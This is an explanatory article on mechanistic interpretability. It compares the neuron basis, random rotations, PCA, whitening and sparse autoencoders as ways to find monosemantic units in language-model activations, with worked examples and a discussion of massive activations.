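# PCA, random rotations and sparse dictionaries as bases for interpreting neural networks

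## What is a monosemantic unit, and what does it mean to rotate the neuron basis?

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from these numbers and the weights that connect them. The obvious way to start is to collect the inputs that make one neuron's number large and look for what they share, but often they share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Image models have such neurons too. One in the classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

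Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Both terms also apply to other units, where a unit is anything whose activity a researcher reads and tries to interpret. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition of a monosemantic unit: a number whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept, where a concept is something a person can describe in ordinary language.

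If neurons make poor units, perhaps the fault lies in the choice of axes. That idea needs a little geometry.

### Activation vectors, directions and rotations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so each activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. These axes are the neuron basis.

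A direction in this space is a vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one. We read an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ along it by taking the dot product, $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x} = u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + \dots$, which is large when $\mathbf{x}$ points the same way as $\mathbf{u}$. Reading a single neuron is the special case that takes the least arithmetic, because $\mathbf{u}$ has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Any direction can therefore serve as a unit.

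A rotation replaces all the axes with new ones that also have length one and are at right angles to one another. If the new axes are the rows of a matrix $R$, the new coordinates are $\mathbf{y} = R\mathbf{x}$, and $R$ satisfies $R^{\top}R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rotation preserves the lengths of the activation vectors and the distances and angles between them. It loses no information, because applying $R^{\top}$ to $\mathbf{y}$ recovers the old coordinates exactly.

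Rotating the neuron basis can change what each coordinate responds to without changing the network. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent concept A by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and concept B by (−0.8, 0.6). The second neuron's activation rises for both concepts, so the neuron is polysemantic. A rotation can make these two directions the new axes. An input with A at strength 5 and no B has the activation vector (3, 4), and its new coordinates are 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. Each new coordinate responds to only one concept.

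The problem specified the right axes in that example, but in a real network they are unknown. A researcher can draw a rotation at random or compute one from the statistics of the activations.

### Covariance, PCA and whitening

The simplest statistics to use are averages over pairs of coordinates. Given $N$ activation vectors $\mathbf{x}_j$ with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\mathbf{x}_j-\boldsymbol{\mu})(\mathbf{x}_j-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}.$$

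The diagonal of the covariance matrix contains each neuron's variance. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two neurons tend to rise above their averages together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the rotation that makes all the off-diagonal entries zero. It factors the covariance matrix as

$$C = V\Lambda V^{\top},$$

where the columns of $V$ are the new axes, the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each of them in descending order. Suppose that two neurons each have variance 5 and that their covariance is 4. The first principal component then points midway between the two neurons and has variance 9. The second lies at right angles to it, along the difference between the neurons, and has variance 1. The total is 10 before and after.

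Whitening goes a step further and rescales the principal components until each has variance one:

$$\mathbf{z} = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

In the example, whitening divides the first component by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space, so unlike PCA it is more than a rotation. Both methods use only statistics of pairs of coordinates, which limits what they can find. Independent component analysis (ICA) whitens first and then uses other statistics to choose a rotation.

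### Where the neuron axes are special

Whether to prefer the neuron basis depends on the part of the network. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each component in turn reads from this vector and adds its result back. Attention components move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. In the model they studied, the residual stream has 128 dimensions. The MLP expands these to 512 neurons, applies the ReLU function to each neuron, and maps the result back to 128 dimensions.

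ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. It turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by a quarter turn, to (1, 3), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −1) instead. An MLP that applied ReLU along different axes would therefore compute a different function. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way are usually called a privileged basis.

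The residual stream has no such step. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from the fact that every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a weight matrix. If we rotate the stream, build the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it and build the same rotation into every matrix that writes to it, the network computes the same function with different coordinates. The one complication is the normalization step, which adjusts the size of the vector before a component reads it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides by the vector's overall magnitude, which rotation doesn't change. With RMSNorm the equivalence is therefore exact, as *ARO* (2026) sets out, provided that the same rotation runs through the whole network from the input embeddings to the output. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean across coordinates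 and scales each coordinate separately, which gives the axes a small role. When Elhage and colleagues applied the rotation to a trained model with an RMSNorm-style normalization, its error on test text barely changed.

Trained networks still show some preference for the residual axes. If a strong feature pointed in a random direction of a 1,280-dimensional stream, it would put only about 3% of its magnitude on each coordinate (one divided by the square root of 1,280). In a 200-million-parameter model of that width, Elhage and colleagues instead found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that reached extreme values. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately, but did not claim to have settled the matter. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*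 explains why the suspicion is reasonable. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and undo the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, whereas Adam gives a different one. Elhage and colleagues also showed that transformers can do without the preference, because a model with a different fixed rotation at every read and write trained just as well.

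The preference also seems slight. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each residual coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another and checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 model pairs, and most of the gap developed during training. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a transformer's privileged axes lie in its MLP and attention components and that the residual stream has none. The measured gap is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that claim, but it is small enough that "almost none" is still a fair description.

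A privileged axis isn't necessarily monosemantic, as de Varda and colleagues also point out. For example, the neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is in an MLP layer, where the architecture privileges every axis.

### Superposition

A network may mix concepts in a neuron because it has fewer neurons than concepts to represent. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

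For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, which a ReLU removes. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement works well if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because two are then rarely active together.

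Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. A version without the ReLU never stored more than two, however sparse the features were. These were tiny networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far the results carry over to real models.

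A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though no features are in superposition.

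### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold more features than dimensions, no set of perpendicular axes has room for them all. The alternative is a sparse dictionary: a long list of directions, usually longer than the number of dimensions, of which only a few combine to rebuild any one activation vector. The usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer whose task is to reproduce its own input. Its hidden units are the latents. The encoder computes how active each latent is,

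$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big),$$

and the decoder adds up the latents' directions, the columns of $W_d$, in those amounts:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d.$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constant offsets that the SAE learns along with the weights. Training minimizes, on average over the data,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1.$$

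The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the summed activity of all the latents, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ most active latents.

The sparsity penalty is essential. Peng and colleagues note that a purely linear autoencoder trained only on reconstruction does no better than PCA. When there are more latents than dimensions, many combinations of directions add up to the same activation vector, and the penalty narrows the choice by favoring combinations with only a few active latents.

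Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on about 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer. The one they examined most closely, which they call A/1, has 4,096 latents.

| Description of the same layer | Number of units | Angles between units | Typical activity on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron basis | 512 | right angles | whatever ReLU leaves above zero |
| Rotated basis (random or PCA) | 512 | right angles | almost every coordinate is nonzero |
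| Sparse dictionary A/1 | 4,096 | any | a few latents |

Some of the 4,096 latents are useless. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 never fired and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens. That still leaves about seven latents for every neuron.

### Evidence that a unit is monosemantic

A label such as "Arabic script" is a hypothesis about a unit, and three kinds of evidence help test it. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the unit is active. Sensitivity is how often the unit is active when the concept is present. The third is the unit's downstream effect, which should make sense given the label.

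Bricken and colleagues worked through all three for a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script, which was convenient to study because a program can recognize it from its character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% at high activation. Inspecting only the strongest examples can therefore be misleading, and it makes many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic.

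Sensitivity was weaker. The latent stayed off on several instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic latent fired instead. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic score for Arabic script, and this correlation reflects both specificity and sensitivity. The latent also raises the probability of Arabic characters as the next token, and subtracting its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. These downstream effects are stronger evidence than they might seem, because the SAE learns from activations alone, without access to how the rest of the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked latents that were easy to check.

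High specificity does not guarantee sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a given latent, and counted how often the latent fired on them. They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, only 82 (about 6%) fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. However, Tian and colleagues had already removed rare latents and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Poorly matched texts do not seem to explain the low sensitivity. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to trigger a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for further real examples.

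All of these checks depend on what counts as one concept. The neuron that most resembles the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which could be counted as several concepts or as the single concept "foreign text". The number of latents for a concept can also depend on the size of the dictionary. For base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, Bricken and colleagues found one latent in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 (one of them mainly for digits) and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, observe that existing measures of monosemanticity rely on labels or another pretrained model to supply the concepts. Their own score needs neither, but they have tested it only on vision and vision-language models.

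## Why can covariance not pick out single concepts?

PCA uses only the covariance matrix, and many different sets of features produce the same covariance matrix. It therefore recovers single features only under special conditions, which the features of a language model are unlikely to meet. PCA is still a natural first attempt at finding better axes because it is fast, has an exact solution and has no settings to tune.

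### From features to covariance

Suppose that a layer forms each activation vector by adding up features,

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_n\mathbf{d}_n,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $a_i$ is the feature's strength on the current token. Suppose also that the strengths vary independently, and that $a_i$ has mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tokens, we get the covariance matrix

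$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-m_i)(a_j-m_j)\big]\,\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}.$$

For two different features the average is zero, because their strengths are independent. For a feature paired with itself it is $v_i$. That leaves

$$C = \sum_{i} v_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}.$$

This formula depends on a feature's activity only through its variance, so a feature that is rarely active but strong can contribute the same matrix as one that is always active and varies a little.

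A layer with two neurons and two features shows what goes wrong. Let $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let each feature be active on 10% of tokens, with strength 1, and otherwise be zero. Each then has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and

$$C = 0.09\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.09\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1224 & 0.0432\\ 0.0432 & 0.0576\end{pmatrix}.$$

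The first principal component is (0.894, 0.447), which points along $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ and has variance 0.144. The second is (0.447, −0.894), which points along $\mathbf{d}_1-\mathbf{d}_2$ and has variance 0.036. The layer has only four possible states, so we can list every reading:

| Active features | Share of tokens | Activation vector | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
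| Neither | 81% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 9% | (1, 0) | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Feature 2 only | 9% | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.894 | −0.447 |
| Both | 1% | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.789 | 0 |

The first component has the same value for either feature. The second responds to both, with opposite signs, and is zero when they occur together, so both components are polysemantic. The neuron basis was better, because the second neuron responds only to feature 2.

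### Why the features are not eigenvectors

The principal components are eigenvectors of $C$, which means that multiplying one of them by $C$ changes its length but not its line. The factor by which the length changes is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along that component. To see whether a feature direction $\mathbf{d}_k$ can be an eigenvector, multiply it by $C$:

$$C\,\mathbf{d}_k = v_k\mathbf{d}_k + \sum_{i\neq k} v_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_k)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

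If $\mathbf{d}_k$ is an eigenvector, this equals $\lambda\mathbf{d}_k$ for some number $\lambda$, and so

$$(v_k-\lambda)\,\mathbf{d}_k + \sum_{i\neq k} v_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_k)\,\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{0}.$$

Suppose that the feature directions are linearly independent, so that a weighted sum of them is zero only if every weight is zero. Because the variances are positive, $\mathbf{d}_k$ can be an eigenvector only if $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_k = 0$ for every other feature $i$. All the feature directions are therefore eigenvectors only if they are mutually orthogonal. In the example, $C\,\mathbf{d}_1 = 0.09\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 0.054\,\mathbf{d}_2$, which is not a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_1$ because the two directions are not orthogonal.

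With more features than dimensions, the directions can't be linearly independent, so the proof no longer applies, but PCA still can't pick out the features. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, if each has variance $v$, their covariance matrix is $1.5v$ times the identity matrix. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector, and nothing distinguishes the three features from the rest. Since the components must be at right angles, PCA could return at most one of the three, and only by chance.

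Any method that uses only the covariance matrix has the same problem as PCA, because layers with different features can have the same covariance matrix. For example, a second layer could have two features that do lie along (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894), each active on 10% of tokens, with strengths of about 1.26 and 0.63. Its covariance matrix would be identical to the one above, so PCA would return the same components for both layers, even though they are mixtures of features in the original layer and single features in this one.

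Information in the data beyond its covariance can distinguish single concepts. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) plots data from two sharply peaked sources, which form an X. Each arm is visibly one of the sources, but the direction of largest variance follows neither arm.

### Equal variances

Orthogonal features are always eigenvectors, but PCA may still fail to recover them. If two orthogonal features both have variance $v$, then $C\,\mathbf{d}_1 = v\mathbf{d}_1$ and $C\,\mathbf{d}_2 = v\mathbf{d}_2$, so any linear combination of $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue $v$. The covariance matrix determines the plane that contains the two features but not their directions within it.

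According to *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023), PCA recovers orthogonal sources, up to sign, if their variances are all different. If some variances are equal, PCA returns arbitrarily rotated axes within each group of sources with equal variance, and if all are equal, the whole set of axes is arbitrary.

Measured variances are never exactly equal, so PCA always produces specific axes, even where they reflect only sampling noise. In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) calculated how large the gap between two variances must be to distinguish it from this noise. They used a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters to compare two normal distributions, one in which two neighbouring variances are equal and one in which they differ. With 1,000 samples, they advise treating two variances as equal if they differ by less than 21%. All but one of the classical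 datasets they checked had at least one pair of neighbouring components below the threshold. Their criterion tends to favour simple models, but the alternatives they tried still gave thresholds of roughly 10–20%.

Interpretability researchers have far more data than that. For a million activation vectors, Szwagier and Pennec's formula gives a threshold of about 1%. But a network layer has many more variances to separate. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and even if the largest variance were a million times the smallest, neighbouring variances would differ by only 0.6% on average. Many components of such a layer could therefore be arbitrary mixtures of their neighbours.

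### Whitening leaves the rotation open

Whitening goes further than PCA by dividing each component by its standard deviation, which in the example is 0.379 for the first component and 0.190 for the second. Switching on feature 1 now moves the whitened vector by (2.36, 2.36), and switching on feature 2 moves it by (2.36, −2.36). These two directions are at right angles, although $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ were not. Whitening makes the feature directions perpendicular whenever a layer has as many linearly independent features as dimensions. In the example, the only remaining step is to rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that each responds to one feature.

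The covariance matrix gives no way to find that angle. Let $Q$ be any rotation and apply it after whitening, so that the full transformation is $W = Q\Lambda^{-1/2}V^{\top}$, where $C = V\Lambda V^{\top}$ as before. The covariance of the result is

$$WCW^{\top} = Q\Lambda^{-1/2}V^{\top}\,V\Lambda V^{\top}\,V\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^{\top} = QQ^{\top} = I.$$

The rotation $Q$ cancels out of the covariance, so the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one whichever $Q$ we choose. We therefore cannot use second moments to distinguish one choice from another.

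Statisticians do pick particular rotations, for other reasons. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, describe five common choices. PCA whitening uses no extra rotation and packs as much of the original variation as possible into the first coordinates. ZCA whitening rotates back afterwards, so that the new coordinates stay as close as possible to the old ones. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix, so that in two dimensions the second new coordinate depends only on the second neuron. On the example they give three different answers:

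| Whitening method | Change when feature 1 switches on | Change when feature 2 switches on |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (2.36, 2.36) | (2.36, −2.36) |
| ZCA | (3.16, −1.05) | (1.05, 3.16) |
| Cholesky | (3.33, 0) | (0, 3.33) |

Cholesky whitening isolates both features only because the second neuron happens to respond to feature 2 alone. If we listed the two neurons in the opposite order, the same method would mix the features again. The covariance matrix after whitening is the identity in every case, so we cannot use it to tell which method has isolated the features.

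Shlens reaches the same result by starting from the matrix that mixes the independent sources. Any invertible mixing matrix is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then a second rotation. If the sources have variance one, the covariance of the mixed data determines the stretch and the second rotation, but the first rotation cancels out. Finding it takes statistics beyond the covariance. ICA looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian, as Liu and Han (2026) do for language models in *ICA Lens*. If the activations followed a normal distribution, no statistic would help, because a whitened normal distribution is the same in every direction.

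Whitening can still be a useful first step if another method then chooses the directions. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) simulated two sparse sources mixed into two dimensions and tried every pair of reading directions. The directions with the sparsest outputs were the ones that best recovered the sources after whitening, but not before.

They then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with and without whitening. In one test, they trained a simple classifier on a single latent for 35 yes-or-no tasks. Whitening raised its average accuracy from about 76% to 81%, both for SAEs with a sparsity penalty and for those that keep a fixed number of active latents. It also made reconstruction slightly worse, lowering the share of variance explained by about four percentage points.

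### When PCA does recover features

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give a theorem that implies PCA can recover the features under certain conditions. If the features are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie in orthogonal directions, one for each dimension, then any rotation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, such as the one PCA finds, recovers the features apart from their order and signs.

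PCA also comes close to recovering a feature's direction when that feature dominates the variance. If feature 1 in the example had strength 3 instead of 1, its variance would be nine times that of feature 2. The first principal component would then lie about 3 degrees from $\mathbf{d}_1$, compared with 27 degrees when the variances are equal. In a layer with many features, this helps only with the dominant one, and the smaller features can still mix in the remaining components.

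Leemann and colleagues call orthogonality "arguably a strong condition", and it looks very strong for text. The simplest obstacle is the number of features. If the 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues found in a 512-dimensional layer correspond even roughly to features, at least seven in eight cannot have their own orthogonal axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that dense or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less harm. If that is right, PCA's conditions are furthest from being met for rare and specific concepts, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to find.

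PCA can fail to recover individual features even when their directions are nearly orthogonal. High-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of nearly orthogonal directions, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features must have approximately orthogonal directions if the vectors that write and read them all have lengths close to one. But if two features have equal variance and overlap even slightly, the principal components in their plane lie exactly along $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_1-\mathbf{d}_2$. Unequal variances help only if the difference is large compared with the overlap. With a dot product of 0.05 and variances that differ by 5%, the first component still lies 30 degrees from the stronger feature.

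Some features may not be even nearly orthogonal. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related semantic features overlap in meaningful ways, though its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features that have human ratings to check them against. PCA forces every pair of components to be orthogonal, and *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that forcing this on related features may distort the concepts they represent.

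Real concepts are also not independent of each other. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Text has many similar pairs, such as legal vocabulary and formal style. When two features often occur together, the covariance matrix gains terms that combine their directions, and even orthogonal features are no longer eigenvectors. If the two have equal variance, PCA again returns their sum and difference.

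### What squared error rewards

For any given number of axes, PCA rebuilds the data with the smallest possible average squared error. This guarantee covers only the total error, so it does not show that the individual axes are meaningful.

Minimizing the error means capturing as much variance as possible, and a feature contributes variance $v_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})^2$ to an axis $\mathbf{u}$. If we keep only one axis in the example, the first principal component, which mixes the two features equally, leaves an average squared error of 0.036. An axis along $\mathbf{d}_1$ leaves a larger error of 0.058.

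A feature's variance also depends on how often it is active. If a feature is either off or active at strength $s$, and is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its variance is $s^2p(1-p)$. At the same strength, a feature that is active half the time would have more than 190 times the variance of one that is active on 0.13% of tokens, the share of Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' data. Because PCA maximizes explained variance, describing the common feature slightly better would count for far more than describing the rare one at all.

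Rare features can still influence the leading components if they share a direction. Suppose that 100 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens at strength 1, and that each has a dot product of 0.3 with one common direction but the features are otherwise orthogonal to each other. An axis along the common direction captures a variance of about 0.009, five times as much as an axis along any single feature (about 0.0018). The leading component will therefore lie close to the common direction and respond to all 100 concepts. It may have a sensible broad interpretation if the concepts are related, but it won't identify any one of them.

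Squared error determines which subspace to keep but not its axes, because every set of axes for that subspace gives the same error. Kanavati and colleagues point out that a linear autoencoder trained to minimize squared error finds the same subspace as PCA, but can describe it with any mixture of the principal components. PCA chooses axes by ordering them by variance, which is a convenient rule with no special connection to concepts. Shlens's *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) attributes the problem to PCA's goal of removing correlations between pairs of coordinates, which can leave plenty of structure in the data.

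Sparsity is one way to use this remaining structure. In the example, describing a token by its features takes 0.20 nonzero numbers on average, because most tokens have no active feature and few have two. Using principal components instead takes 0.37, because a single active feature makes both components nonzero. Both descriptions rebuild the data exactly and so have the same squared error, but a penalty on activity can distinguish them.

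### The precedent in vision

Vision scientists ran into the same problem in the 1990s. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, orientation and scale, and several groups had tried to derive such responses from the statistics of natural images, using learning rules that amount to PCA. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8 × 8 pixel patches from natural scenes. The components were wave-like patterns spread across the patch, and the vast majority looked nothing like the response pattern of any known cortical cell. The first few seemed to have an orientation, but only because they combined a small number of low spatial frequencies, which carry most of the variance in natural images.

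A simple control confirms that the components did not depend on edges. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and an edge appears where many of these waves line up. Randomizing the positions (phases) of the waves destroys the edges but leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged. Olshausen and Field report that images with random phases give principal components that look identical to those of natural scenes.

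Their companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), explains why. Correlations between pairs of pixels depend on the strength of each frequency but not on its phase, and lines and edges involve at least three points at a time. To demonstrate this, Olshausen and Field generated images that matched the statistics of a picture of squiggly lines. The lines did not appear when they matched all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, but the local line structure did when they matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 pixel blocks.

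Covariance is even less able to pick out single directions when components have nearly equal variances, as they can in image patches. Szwagier and Pennec took 500 patches of the same size from ten pictures of flowers and found that the five leading components were better described as a group of two and a group of three, each with a shared variance. Any rotation of the components within a group would fit equally well. The individual components were hard to interpret, but the groups showed recognizable families of low-frequency patterns at every orientation.

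Olshausen and Field solved this by looking for a sparse code. They minimized the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the activity of the coefficients, which is essentially the loss that SAEs use today. They first tested the method on artificial images made from known parts, and it recovered the parts even when they were not orthogonal. They then trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Before training, they filtered the photographs to even out the power across frequencies, because squared error otherwise gives most of its weight to the low ones.

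Most of the learned patterns were oriented and confined to a small part of the patch, much like the responses of simple cells. Their coefficients were also sparser than those of the random patterns from which training began, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) of 20 compared with 7. The random patterns' kurtosis was already high because the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the patterns are, so sparse activity alone is weak evidence that a code captures real structure.

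## What do the principal components of network activations capture?

In the middle layers of many language models, the first principal component mainly separates a few tokens with enormous activation vectors from all the others. It can account for more than 95% of the variance and still reveal almost nothing about the text. Researchers know less about the later components. PCA is more useful when an experimenter builds a dataset around one concept, because that concept then accounts for most of the variance.

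### Tokens with very large norms

In many models, a few tokens have activation vectors with far larger norms (lengths) than the rest because some of their coordinates take extreme values, known as massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports values above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. Under the criterion in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

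These values typically occur on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that many models place before the text. They barely depend on the text itself, and later layers rely on them as a constant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that attention components can leave the residual stream almost unchanged by attending to such a token.

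A few of these tokens can determine the first component because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose that 1% of tokens have activation vectors of length 100 along one direction $\mathbf{u}$, while the other 99% have length 1 and spread evenly over hundreds of other directions. The variance along $\mathbf{u}$ is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, and the variance in all other directions adds up to about 1. The first component therefore holds 99% of the variance, but it only distinguishes the 1% of tokens from the rest.

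Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version for activations that still include their mean. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the BOS token's activation vector and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of the other tokens. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the BOS token's direction. That direction captures $M$ from the BOS token and $\alpha R$ from the others, and the leading direction must capture at least as much. Its share of the total is therefore at least

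$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

If $M$ is 50 times $R$, the share is at least 98%, whatever the other tokens look like. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's contribution to the BOS token in LLaMA3 8B, that token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the activations no longer collapsed towards a single direction.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first component's share of variance after subtracting the mean. In the middle layers of ten models reading Wikipedia text, it ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For six of the models they repeated the analysis without the first position of each text, and then without special tokens such as BOS as well:

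| Model and layer (counting from 0) | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 12 | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

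The first position accounts for nearly all of the effect in GPT-2 and Llama. It clearly doesn't in Pythia and Qwen, though a few tokens elsewhere in the text may still be responsible. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of layer 7 activation vectors with extreme norms in a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the first component's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

The share also depends heavily on the layer. In Pythia-160M it is 5% at the embedding, 93% at layer 3, 45% at layer 10 and 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model it never rises much above 5%, so training produces the dominant component.

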